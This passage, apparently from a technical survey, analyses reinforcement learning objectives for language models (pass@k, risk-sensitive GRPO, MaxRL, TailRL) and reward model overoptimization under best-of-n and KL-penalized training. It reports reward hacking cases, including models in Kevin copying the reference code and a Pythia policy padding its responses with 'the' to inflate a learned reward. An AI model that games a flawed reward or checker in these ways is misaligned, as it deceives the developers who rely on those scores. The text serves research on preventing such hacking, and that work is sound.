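Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, this is 1 − (1−p)^k. Suppose policy A solves each of two prompts half the time, while policy B always solves the first and never the second. Both have an average pass@1 of 50%, but the average pass@10 is 99.9% for A and 50% for B.

When rewards can take more than two values, the counterpart is the expected maximum, which is the average of the highest reward among k responses. This is also the average reward of best-of-k sampling. In the three-response example, it is 1.47 for k = 2.

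Thrampoulidis and colleagues argue for training on pass@k because users typically prompt a model several times and look through the answers for a good one. This assumes that the user, or a program, can recognize the good one.

### Risk-sensitive GRPO

Jiang and colleagues replace the average reward for a prompt with the exponential-utility certainty equivalent from the discussion of risk,

(1/λ) · log( average of exp(λ·r) ).

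As λ approaches 0, this becomes the average reward. It approaches the highest reward among all responses the policy can write when λ is large and positive, and the lowest when λ is large and negative.

To find the advantage, we differentiate. The derivative of the logarithm divides by the average of exp(λ·r), and the gradient of that average is the average of exp(λ·r) · ∇ log π(y|x). Subtracting a constant baseline of 1/λ gives

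A = (1/λ) · ( exp(λ·r) / (average of exp(λ·r)) − 1 ).

Risk-sensitive GRPO estimates the average from the group of sampled responses and leaves the rest of GRPO unchanged. In the example, the ordinary advantages for A, B and C are −0.9, 0.1 and 2.1. With λ = 1 they are −0.81, −0.49 and 2.77, so training now makes B less likely, although B scores above average. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt has no effect, because the constant cancels in the fraction. The scale of the rewards still matters, since multiplying them all by 10 has the same effect on the relative advantages as multiplying λ by 10.

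### Escaping a good but not excellent response

One reason to push B down is that raising it can make C, the better response, less likely. Suppose a policy has a separate parameter for each response and currently returns A 5% of the time, B 94% and C 1%. The average reward is 0.97, which gives C an advantage of 2.03 and B an advantage of 0.03. Because the policy returns B 94 times as often as C, the average update raises B's parameter by more than C's (0.028 compared with 0.020, times the learning rate), and C's probability falls.

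Jiang and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever some response scores between the worst and the best. They also prove that a large enough λ always prevents it. A sufficient value is

λ ≥ log(1/q) / Δ,

where q is the current probability of the best response and Δ is its lead over the second best. This gives 2.3 in the example, though λ = 1 already makes C more likely.

A third result shows that setting λ too high leaves little for training to improve. The fraction in the advantage can't exceed 1/q, so C's advantage is at most (1/q − 1)/λ, which shrinks as λ grows. At a very large λ, every policy that can produce C at all has nearly the same value.

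The demonstration uses 100 actions with fixed rewards. The best action earns 1.0, but the policy starts concentrated on one that earns 0.6. With λ below 4, the policy stayed at 0.6. With λ of 4 or more, it reached 1.0, although more slowly at the highest values of λ.

Risk-seeking training can't learn from a response that the policy never samples, and a response with a probability of 1% appears in only about 15% of groups of 16 samples.

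### With 0/1 rewards, risk-seeking means weighting hard prompts

The trap requires a reward between the worst and the best, so it can't occur within a prompt whose rewards are only 0 or 1. A small enough step on that prompt's average reward always raises p. With such rewards, the objective becomes (1/λ) · log(1 + p·(e^λ − 1)), which gives extra weight to hard prompts. Pass@k also gives them extra weight, because its slope, k·(1−p)^(k−1), is larger when p is small.

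The table shows the weight on a gain in p, relative to the weight for a prompt that the policy solves half the time, assuming large groups.

| Objective | p = 1% | p = 50% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential utility, λ = 2 | 3.9 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Pass@4 | 7.8 | 1 | 0.000008 |
| log p | 50 | 1 | 0.51 |

Training on pass@4 gives almost no weight to prompts that the policy nearly always solves, since four tries are already enough. This can lower pass@1. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) constructs a case with an easy prompt (p of about 0.86) and a hard one (about 0.10) whose gradients point in almost opposite directions. Pass@10 gives the hard prompt a weight of about 3.9 and the easy one almost none. A single training step on pass@10 raised pass@10 but lowered pass@1.

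### Results on mathematics

Jiang and colleagues trained several models with λ = 2. The table gives pass@1 and pass@32, averaged over the six tests. The last column shows results for a method by Mahdavi and colleagues that trains on pass@4.

| Model, training data | Before training | GRPO | Risk-sensitive GRPO | Pass@4 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath | 6.7 / 30.5 | 21.4 / 37.5 | 21.3 / 42.0 | 20.4 / 42.3 |
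| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 4.9 / 28.7 | 26.6 / 45.3 | 28.6 / 48.3 | 26.2 / 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 4.9 / 28.7 | 24.5 / 40.0 | 26.4 / 44.5 | 22.9 / 44.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 14.8 / 38.4 | 27.7 / 48.1 | 30.3 / 53.1 | – |

Risk-sensitive GRPO beat GRPO by 3 to 5 points on pass@32, and matched it or led by up to about 3 points on pass@1. The pass@4 method did slightly better still on pass@32 but worse on pass@1, as expected from the weights. Five of the six tests have only 30 or 40 problems, so 3 points on one of them is about one problem. The baseline also seems to be GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, since the paper treats GRPO as the case λ = 0. The original GRPO, which includes that division, already gives hard prompts some extra weight.

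With more than 256 tries, several GRPO policies solved fewer problems than the models they started from. Risk-sensitive GRPO avoided this with the Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen3 models, but not with Llama or the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B.

Models trained with a larger λ solved more of the training problems at least once, but their training reward rose more slowly, and λ = 2 was the best compromise. Jiang and colleagues also tried lowering λ during training and raising it for harder prompts, but neither improved pass@1 over a fixed λ of 2.

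### Log p as a mixture of every k

Someone who trains on pass@k has to choose k. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the choice by maximizing log p. The Taylor series of the logarithm is

log p = −( (1−p) + (1−p)²/2 + (1−p)³/3 + … ),

and (1−p)^k is the probability that k tries all fail. The gradient of log p is therefore the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, plus a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term.

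Estimating every term would take unlimited samples. But if we draw N responses and average ∇ log π over the correct ones, counting zero when there are none, the expected result is exactly the sum of the first N terms. Drawing more samples therefore brings the objective closer to log p, whereas in ordinary training it only reduces noise.

This estimator matches fine-tuning on a group's correct samples, whose weights we met earlier. The method, MaxRL, also subtracts a baseline, which gives the advantage (r − group mean)/(group mean). If one response in eight is correct, it gets 7 and each of the others gets −1, compared with 2.65 and −0.38 under GRPO. If seven are correct, they get 0.14 each and the wrong one gets −1. (Skipping groups without a correct response removes the last of the N terms.)

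Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL's pass@1 matched or beat GRPO's on all four main tests. At high k, MaxRL's pass@k was better than the starting model's in seven of eight comparisons, while GRPO's was often worse. With 4,096 tries at each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, the 4-billion-parameter starting model and the GRPO policy each solved 23, and the MaxRL policy solved 27.

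### Do these results show that log p is the right objective?

Davis and Recht saw no reason to prefer any h(p) to p itself, because they all have the same solution when the policy is flexible enough. MaxRL's results don't refute this, but they show that training can stop far from that solution. In one experiment, a small model learned to solve mazes by training on a million different ones. The leave-one-out method, which directly maximizes p, did worse on pass@1 with 128 responses per maze than MaxRL did with four.

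Training directly on the final measure can improve it less than another method does. PKPO, a method by Walder and Karkhanis, maximizes pass@k for a chosen k. After training on pass@16, it reached a pass@16 of 76.7% on the mazes, compared with 92.2% for MaxRL. On a set of school mathematics problems, PKPO scored 53.6% and MaxRL scored 60.3%.

The main argument for log p is that it trains well when many prompts start with a low p. But on the school problems, GRPO and the leave-one-out method reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook them only after about 30. A developer with a small budget might therefore prefer one of the first two. MaxRL also produced larger gradients in the Qwen3 runs, and since the methods shared their other settings, some of its lead may come from larger steps.

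In *CurveRL*, Sun and colleagues conclude that no choice of h is preferable without a specific design goal. The evidence so far supports this, because it justifies using a concave h as a training technique but not as a definition of success.

### Continuous rewards

Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend MaxRL to rewards between 0 and 1. Any threshold τ turns such a reward into a right-or-wrong one, depending on whether the response scores above τ. The average reward equals the probability of exceeding τ, averaged over all thresholds. Their method, TailRL, averages the logarithm of that probability instead:

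average over τ of log P(r > τ).

Suppose one policy always earns 0.5 and another earns 0 or 1 with equal chance, so their average rewards are the same. Under TailRL, the second policy has a value of log 0.5 = −0.69, while the first has a value of minus infinity because its reward never exceeds any threshold above 0.5. The gradient is again a sum over every k with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, but each term is now the gradient of the expected maximum of k rewards.

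Each threshold has one unit of credit, which the responses above it share equally. If responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 3, B and C share the credit for thresholds between 0 and 1, and C alone gets the credit between 1 and 3. B's total is 0.5 and C's is 2.5. Subtracting the group's mean of 1 gives A, B and C advantages of −1, −0.5 and 1.5. C's lead over B is four times B's lead over A, compared with twice under the raw rewards.

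TailRL is therefore cardinal, and it counts all thresholds equally. Ramasubramanian and colleagues prove that any other positive weighting of thresholds is equivalent to a monotone transformation of the rewards before training. Equal weighting is a reasonable default for a measured quantity such as running time. But when the reward is learned from comparisons, equal weighting relies on the reward model's scale to determine which levels of quality matter.

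Their clearest experiment trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to make C++ programs faster. A wrong program received a reward of 0, and a correct one received a reward equal to its speed relative to the original. At first, 74.4% of the model's programs were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. Both GRPO and the leave-one-out method taught the model to copy the original, which reliably gives a reward of 1. The model trained with TailRL wrote more wrong programs but reached an average reward of 2.92. On new problems, its best of 1,024 programs averaged 7.7 times the original's speed, compared with 0.98 times for GRPO.

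Here training for the average response failed even to maximize the average reward, because the policy got stuck on a good but not excellent response. The advantage of training for the best response disappears when excellent responses are common. In a maze task, the methods' results differed greatly when the starting policy found the shortest path once in 10,000 tries, but much less when its success rate approached 1%.

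### When a high reward may be a mistake

In all these experiments, a program computed the reward by checking an answer, measuring a distance or timing some code, so a rare high reward was almost always a real success. When a high reward may instead be an error, selecting the best response and training for it both become riskier.

Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the user receives one of the accepted answers at random. For a prompt that the policy solves 1% of the time, pass@256 is 92%, but the user gets a correct answer only about 17% of the time, because most accepted answers are wrong, and drawing more responses doesn't change that. MaxRL's largest savings, up to about 20 times fewer samples than GRPO for the same result, also assume a perfect checker.

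Checker errors also distort training. If a checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, a prompt that the policy never solves looks like one that it solves 1% of the time. With groups of 16, MaxRL gives that prompt about seven times the weight of one that the policy solves half the time, and all of this weight reinforces wrong answers. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) cites an experiment in which checker noise of up to 20% lowered performance by only about one point, but *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that other researchers dispute how harmless such noise is. Even if ordinary training tolerates this noise, training that gives extra weight to rare successes may not.

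Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) saw the problem in *Kevin*, when they trained models to write fast code for graphics processors. Smaller models often copied or called the reference program instead of writing their own. When a model couldn't solve a task, probably only these cheats earned a reward, and normalizing the advantages reinforced them disproportionately. The researchers switched to a stronger model and gave zero reward to any response that used the reference library's functions.

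A learned reward can't be repaired so directly, because nobody has a list of its errors. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses. Their base probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a spurious feature gives the rarest and worst one the highest reward. The reward model looks fine on typical samples because it ranks the two common responses correctly. A group of 16 samples contains the worst response 28% of the time. If it appears once and λ is large enough, only that response has a positive advantage, so training lowers the probability of both the best response and the mediocre one.

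No published study seems to have tested risk-sensitive GRPO, MaxRL or TailRL on a learned reward model. MaxRL would also need a reward model whose zero is meaningful. Tajwar and colleagues extend it to continuous rewards by dividing each reward's difference from the group mean by that mean, which gives A, B and C advantages of −1, −0.25 and 1.25. Adding 10 to every reward shrinks these to −0.12, −0.03 and 0.15, even though both sets of rewards fit comparisons between responses to the same prompt equally well. Risk-sensitive GRPO and TailRL don't have this problem, because adding a constant to every reward leaves their advantages unchanged.

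The closest evidence comes from Balashankar and colleagues, who prepared a policy for best-of-4 selection by training it on a steep exponential of the quantile reward. This helped, so aiming for the top of a learned reward isn't always harmful. But their reward had a fixed upper limit, a KL penalty restrained the policy, and the results were scored by a larger reward model rather than by people.

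Work on learned rewards more often focuses on the lowest-scoring responses than on the highest. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that maximizes the average reward of the worst fraction of responses, and the method in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) limits how often a policy writes responses that a learned model of harm scores as very harmful. Both methods still depend on the accuracy of a learned model, but if that model underrates a good response, they only make the response rarer, whereas a search for the highest score will find the bad responses that a model overrates.

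## Does using only the order prevent overoptimization?

Best-of-n sampling returns an overrated response whenever it ranks first, even by a small margin. Ignoring the sizes of rewards therefore can't rule out overoptimization, and experiments have found it in best-of-n since 2022. Whether an ordinal method is safer than a cardinal one depends on the kind of error in the learned reward.

### The rise and fall of true quality

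Measuring overoptimization requires many judgements of true quality, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

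Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. If the base policy's average gold reward is set to 0, the gold reward of the optimized policy followed these curves:

best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method and reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve returns to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

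The two methods used very different amounts of KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence grows roughly as log n. For reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, it grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps, and the gold reward rose and fell at much higher KL divergence than for best-of-n. A policy can also change in ways that affect neither reward, which adds divergence without adding optimization. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different algorithms optimize. It is a better measure when the algorithm stays the same and only the reward changes, as in Wang and colleagues' test of the log-sigmoid.

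When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the learned reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first gained less gold reward for the same learned reward, but its gold reward peaked higher. In this experiment, the ordinal method was no safer than the cardinal one.

Later studies found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to the win rates of DPO and similar methods, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) measured best-of-n on school mathematics problems, where the correct answers are known. With several reward models, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, so the fall isn't limited to experiments in which one reward model judges another.

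### Errors of order and errors of size

A learned reward can put two responses in the wrong order, or it can order them correctly but get the size of the gap between them wrong. Only the first error affects best-of-n. A huge reward for a bad response involves both errors, and it affects the two methods differently.

Suppose the base policy writes a particular bad response once in a thousand samples, and the reward model ranks it above everything else. All other responses have rewards close to 0. The table shows how often each method returns the bad response.

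| Reward of the bad response | Best-of-16 | Best-of-1,000 | KL-penalized optimum, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6% | 63% | 13% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 63% | 96% |
| 20 | 1.6% | 63% | over 99.99% |

Once the bad response ranks first, increasing its reward further doesn't affect best-of-n, but it can make the KL-penalized policy return that response almost every time. A bounded reward also limits this effect. With the quantile reward and β = 0.1, the bad response becomes at most about ten times as likely, so the policy returns it about 1% of the time. Both methods still favor the bad response, though, and best-of-n returns it more often as n grows.

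Not every error in order makes quality fall. Gao and colleagues consider a learned reward that equals the true value plus independent noise, where both follow normal distributions. Each additional point of learned reward then brings

(variance of the true value) / (variance of the true value + variance of the noise)

points of true value. Noise makes the gain smaller than the learned reward suggests, but true value still rises throughout. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.

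### High reward at almost no distance

The KL penalty is meant to keep a policy near the base policy, where the reward model is more reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this can fail when the reward model's errors have heavy tails. A distribution has a heavy tail if its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay. Power laws have heavy tails, while the normal distribution has a light one.

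They prove that if the learned reward has a heavy tail under the base policy, some policy reaches any average reward we name at any KL divergence above zero, however small. The proof constructs such a policy. We choose a high reward t and raise the total probability of all responses that score above t to c/t, keeping their proportions to one another. All other responses become slightly less likely. Since the favored responses score at least t, the average reward rises by about c or more. The cost is roughly

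KL ≈ (c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(r > t) ),

where P(r > t) is the base policy's probability of scoring above t. With a heavy tail, −log P(r > t) grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t increases.

If c = 10 and the base policy scores above t with probability 1/t³, then at t = 1,000 the new policy writes an extreme response 1% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.15. At t = 100,000, it writes one 0.01% of the time, at a divergence of 0.0024. The average reward rises by about 15 in both cases, because responses above t score 1.5·t on average. If rewards followed a standard normal distribution, the same construction at t = 1,000 would have a KL divergence of about 5,000.

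Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value has a light tail, a tiny KL divergence can change its average only slightly. The policy therefore gets an enormous learned reward for responses that are, on average, about as good as before.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together under an ordinary KL penalty. They think the failure is more likely when developers adjust the penalty to hold the divergence at a target. To demonstrate the failure, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO and a target divergence of 0.5. A reward model's score stood in for true value. The learned reward was that score plus a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often a response contained the word "the". The policy learned to fill its responses with "the", and the learned reward exceeded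 a billion.

A bounded reward makes this impossible, because a policy can't raise the average of rewards between 0 and 1 by more than √(KL/2), which is 0.035 at a divergence of 0.0024. The bound applies to quantiles and to the centered sigmoid. Clipping would also have prevented the failure in the PPO experiment.

The bound must apply to each response's reward, not to the average. If a developer applies a bounded function to the average reward, a policy that has almost reached the upper bound can improve the objective only by reducing its KL divergence. The construction above reduces this divergence, so near-optimal policies gain almost no true value. Bounding each reward also has a drawback when true value has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, which would treat a large loss the same as a ruinous one.

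### Heavy-tailed errors can also decide the ranking

This construction doesn't work for best-of-n, because best-of-n's divergence grows with n regardless of the rewards. But heavy-tailed errors can still determine which response ranks first. Suppose the learned reward is V + X, where V is the true value and X is an independent error. Kwa and colleagues consider a policy that draws at random from all responses with a learned reward above t. They prove that as t increases, this policy's average true value falls back to the base policy's average if X has a sufficiently heavy tail and V has a much lighter one.

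A response with true value v clears the threshold if its error exceeds t − v. Compared with a response whose true value is 0, its chance is larger by the factor

P(X > t − v) / P(X > t).

If the error X in a learned reward satisfies P(X > t) = 1/t³, a response with a true value of 2 is 6% more likely than one with a true value of 0 to score above t = 100, and only 0.6% more likely to score above t = 1,000. At a very high threshold, good and bad responses are almost equally likely to score above it, so the responses that do are barely better on average than a random sample. If the error is standard normal instead, the response with a true value of 2 is about 80 million times as likely as the other to score above 10.

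This result carries over to best-of-n. Drawing from all responses above a threshold is the same as drawing from the top fraction q, as a quantilizer does. In best-of-n, the winner's quantile u has density n·u^(n−1). This density rises with u, so it is a mixture of flat densities over top fractions of different sizes. Best-of-n is therefore equivalent to choosing q at random, with an average of 2/(n+1), and then drawing from the top fraction q. As n grows, q shrinks towards zero and the threshold rises without limit, so the gain in true value vanishes even though best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards.

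The outcome is better when the error's tail is lighter than every exponential. In that case, if true value has no upper limit, the winner's average true value grows without limit as n increases. If the tail is exactly exponential, a given true value raises a response's chance of scoring above a threshold by the same factor at every threshold, so the winner's average true value typically levels off.

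Independent light-tailed errors do little harm to KL-penalized training either. The optimal policy multiplies base probabilities by

exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β).

The second factor doesn't depend on V, so the distribution of true values is the same as if the reward contained no error. The error's only effect is that part of the policy's KL divergence comes from selecting for it.

Kwa and colleagues checked the best-of-n results in a simulation with up to 65,536 draws. The true value had a standard deviation of 2, and the error had a standard deviation of 1 except in one extreme case, a Lévy distribution with infinite variance. With normal errors, the winner's true value rose throughout. With heavy-tailed errors, it usually began to fall between n = 100 and n = 1,000. With the Lévy distribution, it never rose noticeably above its starting level. When the error has a standard deviation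 of 1, the correlation between learned reward and true value is 0.89, so a developer who tested such a reward model on ordinary responses would see little wrong with it.

### Why light tails are not enough

The rewards from the models that Kwa and colleagues examined didn't appear to have heavy tails. Starling 7B, an open reward model, gave roughly normally distributed rewards to 16,000 responses from a Llama 2 chat model. Kwa and colleagues also searched for sequences of tokens with unusually high rewards, but the best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A better search might still find a sequence that raises the average reward more for the same divergence.

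If errors were both light-tailed and independent of true value, the gold reward should not have fallen in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on true value, because responses that exploit the reward model tend to have features people dislike.

Dependence can matter even when errors look harmless on average. In one of their examples, true value follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores excellent and terrible responses perfectly, but adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to all responses with a true value between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of true value. At very large n, however, the winner is almost always a mediocre response with a lucky error, so its true value approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but mediocre responses with a true value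 near 1 need the least luck to win.)

### Where more draws stop helping

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's worth. They analyze the fall using quantiles, so their results for best-of-n don't depend on the sizes of rewards.

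Let v(u) be the average true value of responses at learned quantile u. If we treat n as continuous, the average true value of best-of-n changes with n at the rate

average, over the winners, of v(u) · (1/n + log u).

The term in brackets is positive for quantiles above e^(−1/n) and negative below. This threshold is 0.90 for n = 10 and 0.99 for n = 100. Raising n moves probability from winners below the threshold to winners above it, so it helps only if the winners above it are better on average. At n = 100, the result depends on how well the reward model orders the top few percent of responses, which are rare in ordinary test data.

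Khalaf and colleagues state that if the true value is bounded and non-negative, its average either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. The average can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. They call the rise and fall inevitable, but it isn't, because their result also allows steady improvement.

The claim about a single turn needs another condition. Suppose the true value is 1 for responses between the median and the 99th percentile and for the top 0.01%, and 0 for the rest. The average is then 0.93 at n = 6, 0.05 at n = 460 and almost 1 at n = 100,000, so it turns twice, first down and then up. The average is guaranteed to turn at most once if v(u) does.

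Hedging limits overoptimization by stopping where the true score peaks. The HedgeTune algorithm finds this point using a sample of responses with both learned and true scores. It tunes the number of draws, n, for best-of-n, and the temperature, with n fixed, for softmax selection. A third method, best-of-Poisson, draws one response plus a Poisson-distributed number of additional responses, and returns the best. With quantiles as rewards, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 above that of the exponentially tilted policy with the same average reward.

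Khalaf and colleagues report that hedging gave a better trade-off between true reward and divergence than standard best-of-n. However, hedging needs some true scores, and it only limits how far the method relies on the ranking, without changing the ranking itself.

### What reward sizes can add

In best-of-n, increasing n makes the sample more likely to contain an excellent response, but also more likely to contain one whose learned reward is too high. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows how this tradeoff limits best-of-n's performance.

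They measure the reward model's error, ε, as the root-mean-square difference between learned and true rewards over the base policy's responses. They then compare best-of-n with any better policy π. Let C be the average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over that policy's own responses, which is small if the base policy often writes the same things. If R is the highest possible reward and n is large enough, the true reward of best-of-n falls short of the better policy's by at most about

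R·C/n + √n · ε,

leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor. The first term is the risk of not drawing a good enough response. The second comes from errors in the reward model. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, so it can raise the average squared error at most n-fold, and the typical error √n-fold.

At the best n, the shortfall is on the order of ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't do better in general. They also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below about √C·ε. If ε is 0.001, the two rates are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants and C. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n matches the lower rate only when the better policy raises no single response's probability by more than a modest factor.

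Their alternative uses the sizes of the rewards. It aims for the policy

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · max(0, (r(x,y) − m)/η),

where η sets the strength of the penalty and m makes the probabilities sum to 1. This policy maximizes the average reward when a chi-squared penalty, which is half the average squared difference between π/π₀ and 1 under the base policy, replaces the KL penalty. Weights grow in a straight line with the reward, not exponentially. The algorithm estimates m from a sample and then accepts or rejects responses in proportion to their weights.

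In the three-response example, the chi-squared rule with η = 1 changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 50%, 30% and 20% to 5%, 33% and 62%. If all three rewards were ten times smaller, the new probabilities would be 45.5%, 30.3% and 24.2%. Best-of-2 gives 25%, 39% and 36% in both cases. The chi-squared rule therefore moves far from the base policy only when the predicted gain is large, and stays close to it when the predicted gain is small enough to be an error.

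With the right η, the shortfall is on the order of √C·ε, which is the best any method can guarantee. Drawing more samples doesn't weaken this guarantee, because η rather than n limits how far the policy moves. Huang and colleagues call the rule pessimistic because it discounts high rewards for responses that the base policy rarely produces. They note that an exponentially tilted policy can fail to achieve the same guarantee at any β, so the advantage depends on how a method uses the sizes of the rewards as well as whether it uses them.

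They compared the rule with best-of-8,192, using Phi-3-Mini as the base policy and four reward models. The table gives the percentage improvement in accuracy over the base policy, with the pessimistic rule first and best-of-n second.

| Task | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma (2B) | Llama (3B) | ArmoRM (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
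| MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH (advanced problems) | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

The pessimistic rule did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but the reported margins of error are about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 to 6 points on the other tests, so only the difference with the smallest reward model on GSM8K is clear. The researchers also chose the best η for each case but kept n at 8,192 instead of stopping best-of-n at its peak.

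The theorem shows that discarding reward sizes can hurt performance in the worst case, while the experiments mostly show the harm from leaving n untuned with a weak reward model. A quantilizer uses only ranks and also separates the number of draws from the strength of optimization, so adding one to the comparison would show how much of the benefit comes from reward sizes.

### Ordinal and cardinal use on the same responses

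As of 2026, no study seems to have directly compared training on ordinal, bounded and raw rewards at equal KL divergence. The closest evidence comes from *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), which applied best-of-n and exponential tilting to the same responses.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the true rewards. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by the large model. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 responses, then either picked the best of n or reweighted the whole pool in proportion to exp(r/β).

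With both methods, the peak in true reward grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This is slow growth, since 500 times as many comparisons raise √log M by only 40%. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about as well. The results suggest that ordinal and cardinal methods benefit similarly from more data, but the fits don't show which method has the higher peak. The researchers also reweighted a pool of responses instead of training a policy. Reweighting can't move towards responses outside the pool, which protects the cardinal method from the rarest errors.

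Their theory gives a reason to expect little difference. If the true values of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy can gain more than

σ · √(2·KL),

which matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. The comparisons impose a second limit of σ·√(2·log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues prove that a purely ordinal rule can come close to the first limit when comparisons are plentiful. It ranks a fixed set of responses by comparing every pair, then returns the highest-ranked member of a random subset. When comparisons are scarce, it comes within a factor of about √2 of the second limit. Reward sizes can therefore add little in this setting.

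Huang and colleagues reach a less favorable conclusion about best-of-n because they assume the errors can occur where they do the most harm. Aouad and colleagues ask what the best use of the comparisons could achieve, so their theory predicts that gains level off rather than fall. In practice, developers use whatever ranking their reward model produces.

### Repairing the order

Ranks and bounded rewards keep one extreme value from dominating, but they don't reveal when a response is ranked incorrectly. Detecting that requires new information or a better reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models by using each for best-of-n with up to 405 draws, which gives a KL divergence of about 5. Of the three, the standard Bradley–Terry model gave its chosen responses the highest normalized scores, but those responses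 received the lowest scores from a separate gold model. Since all three used the same method at the same divergence, the difference in gold scores must come from how they ranked the responses.

Another option is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their reinforcement learning curve. If a developer covers a distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each, the gold reward rises by

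b · d · log k

compared with a single round. This is an extrapolation, not an experiment. It assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. The formula also leaves the constant a unchanged, so new rounds would help against errors on unfamiliar responses but not against ordinary noise.

*From Curiosity to Caution* changes the ranking without new comparisons. It estimates how uncertain the reward model is about each response, subtracts this estimate from the reward and returns the response with the highest result. An unfamiliar response therefore needs a larger lead in reward to win. The last step is still best-of-n, but the size of the lead now matters. If a response leads by 1 point and its uncertainty is 2 points higher than the runner-up's, it loses. If a monotone transformation increased its lead to 5 points while the uncertainty estimates stayed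 the same, it would win.
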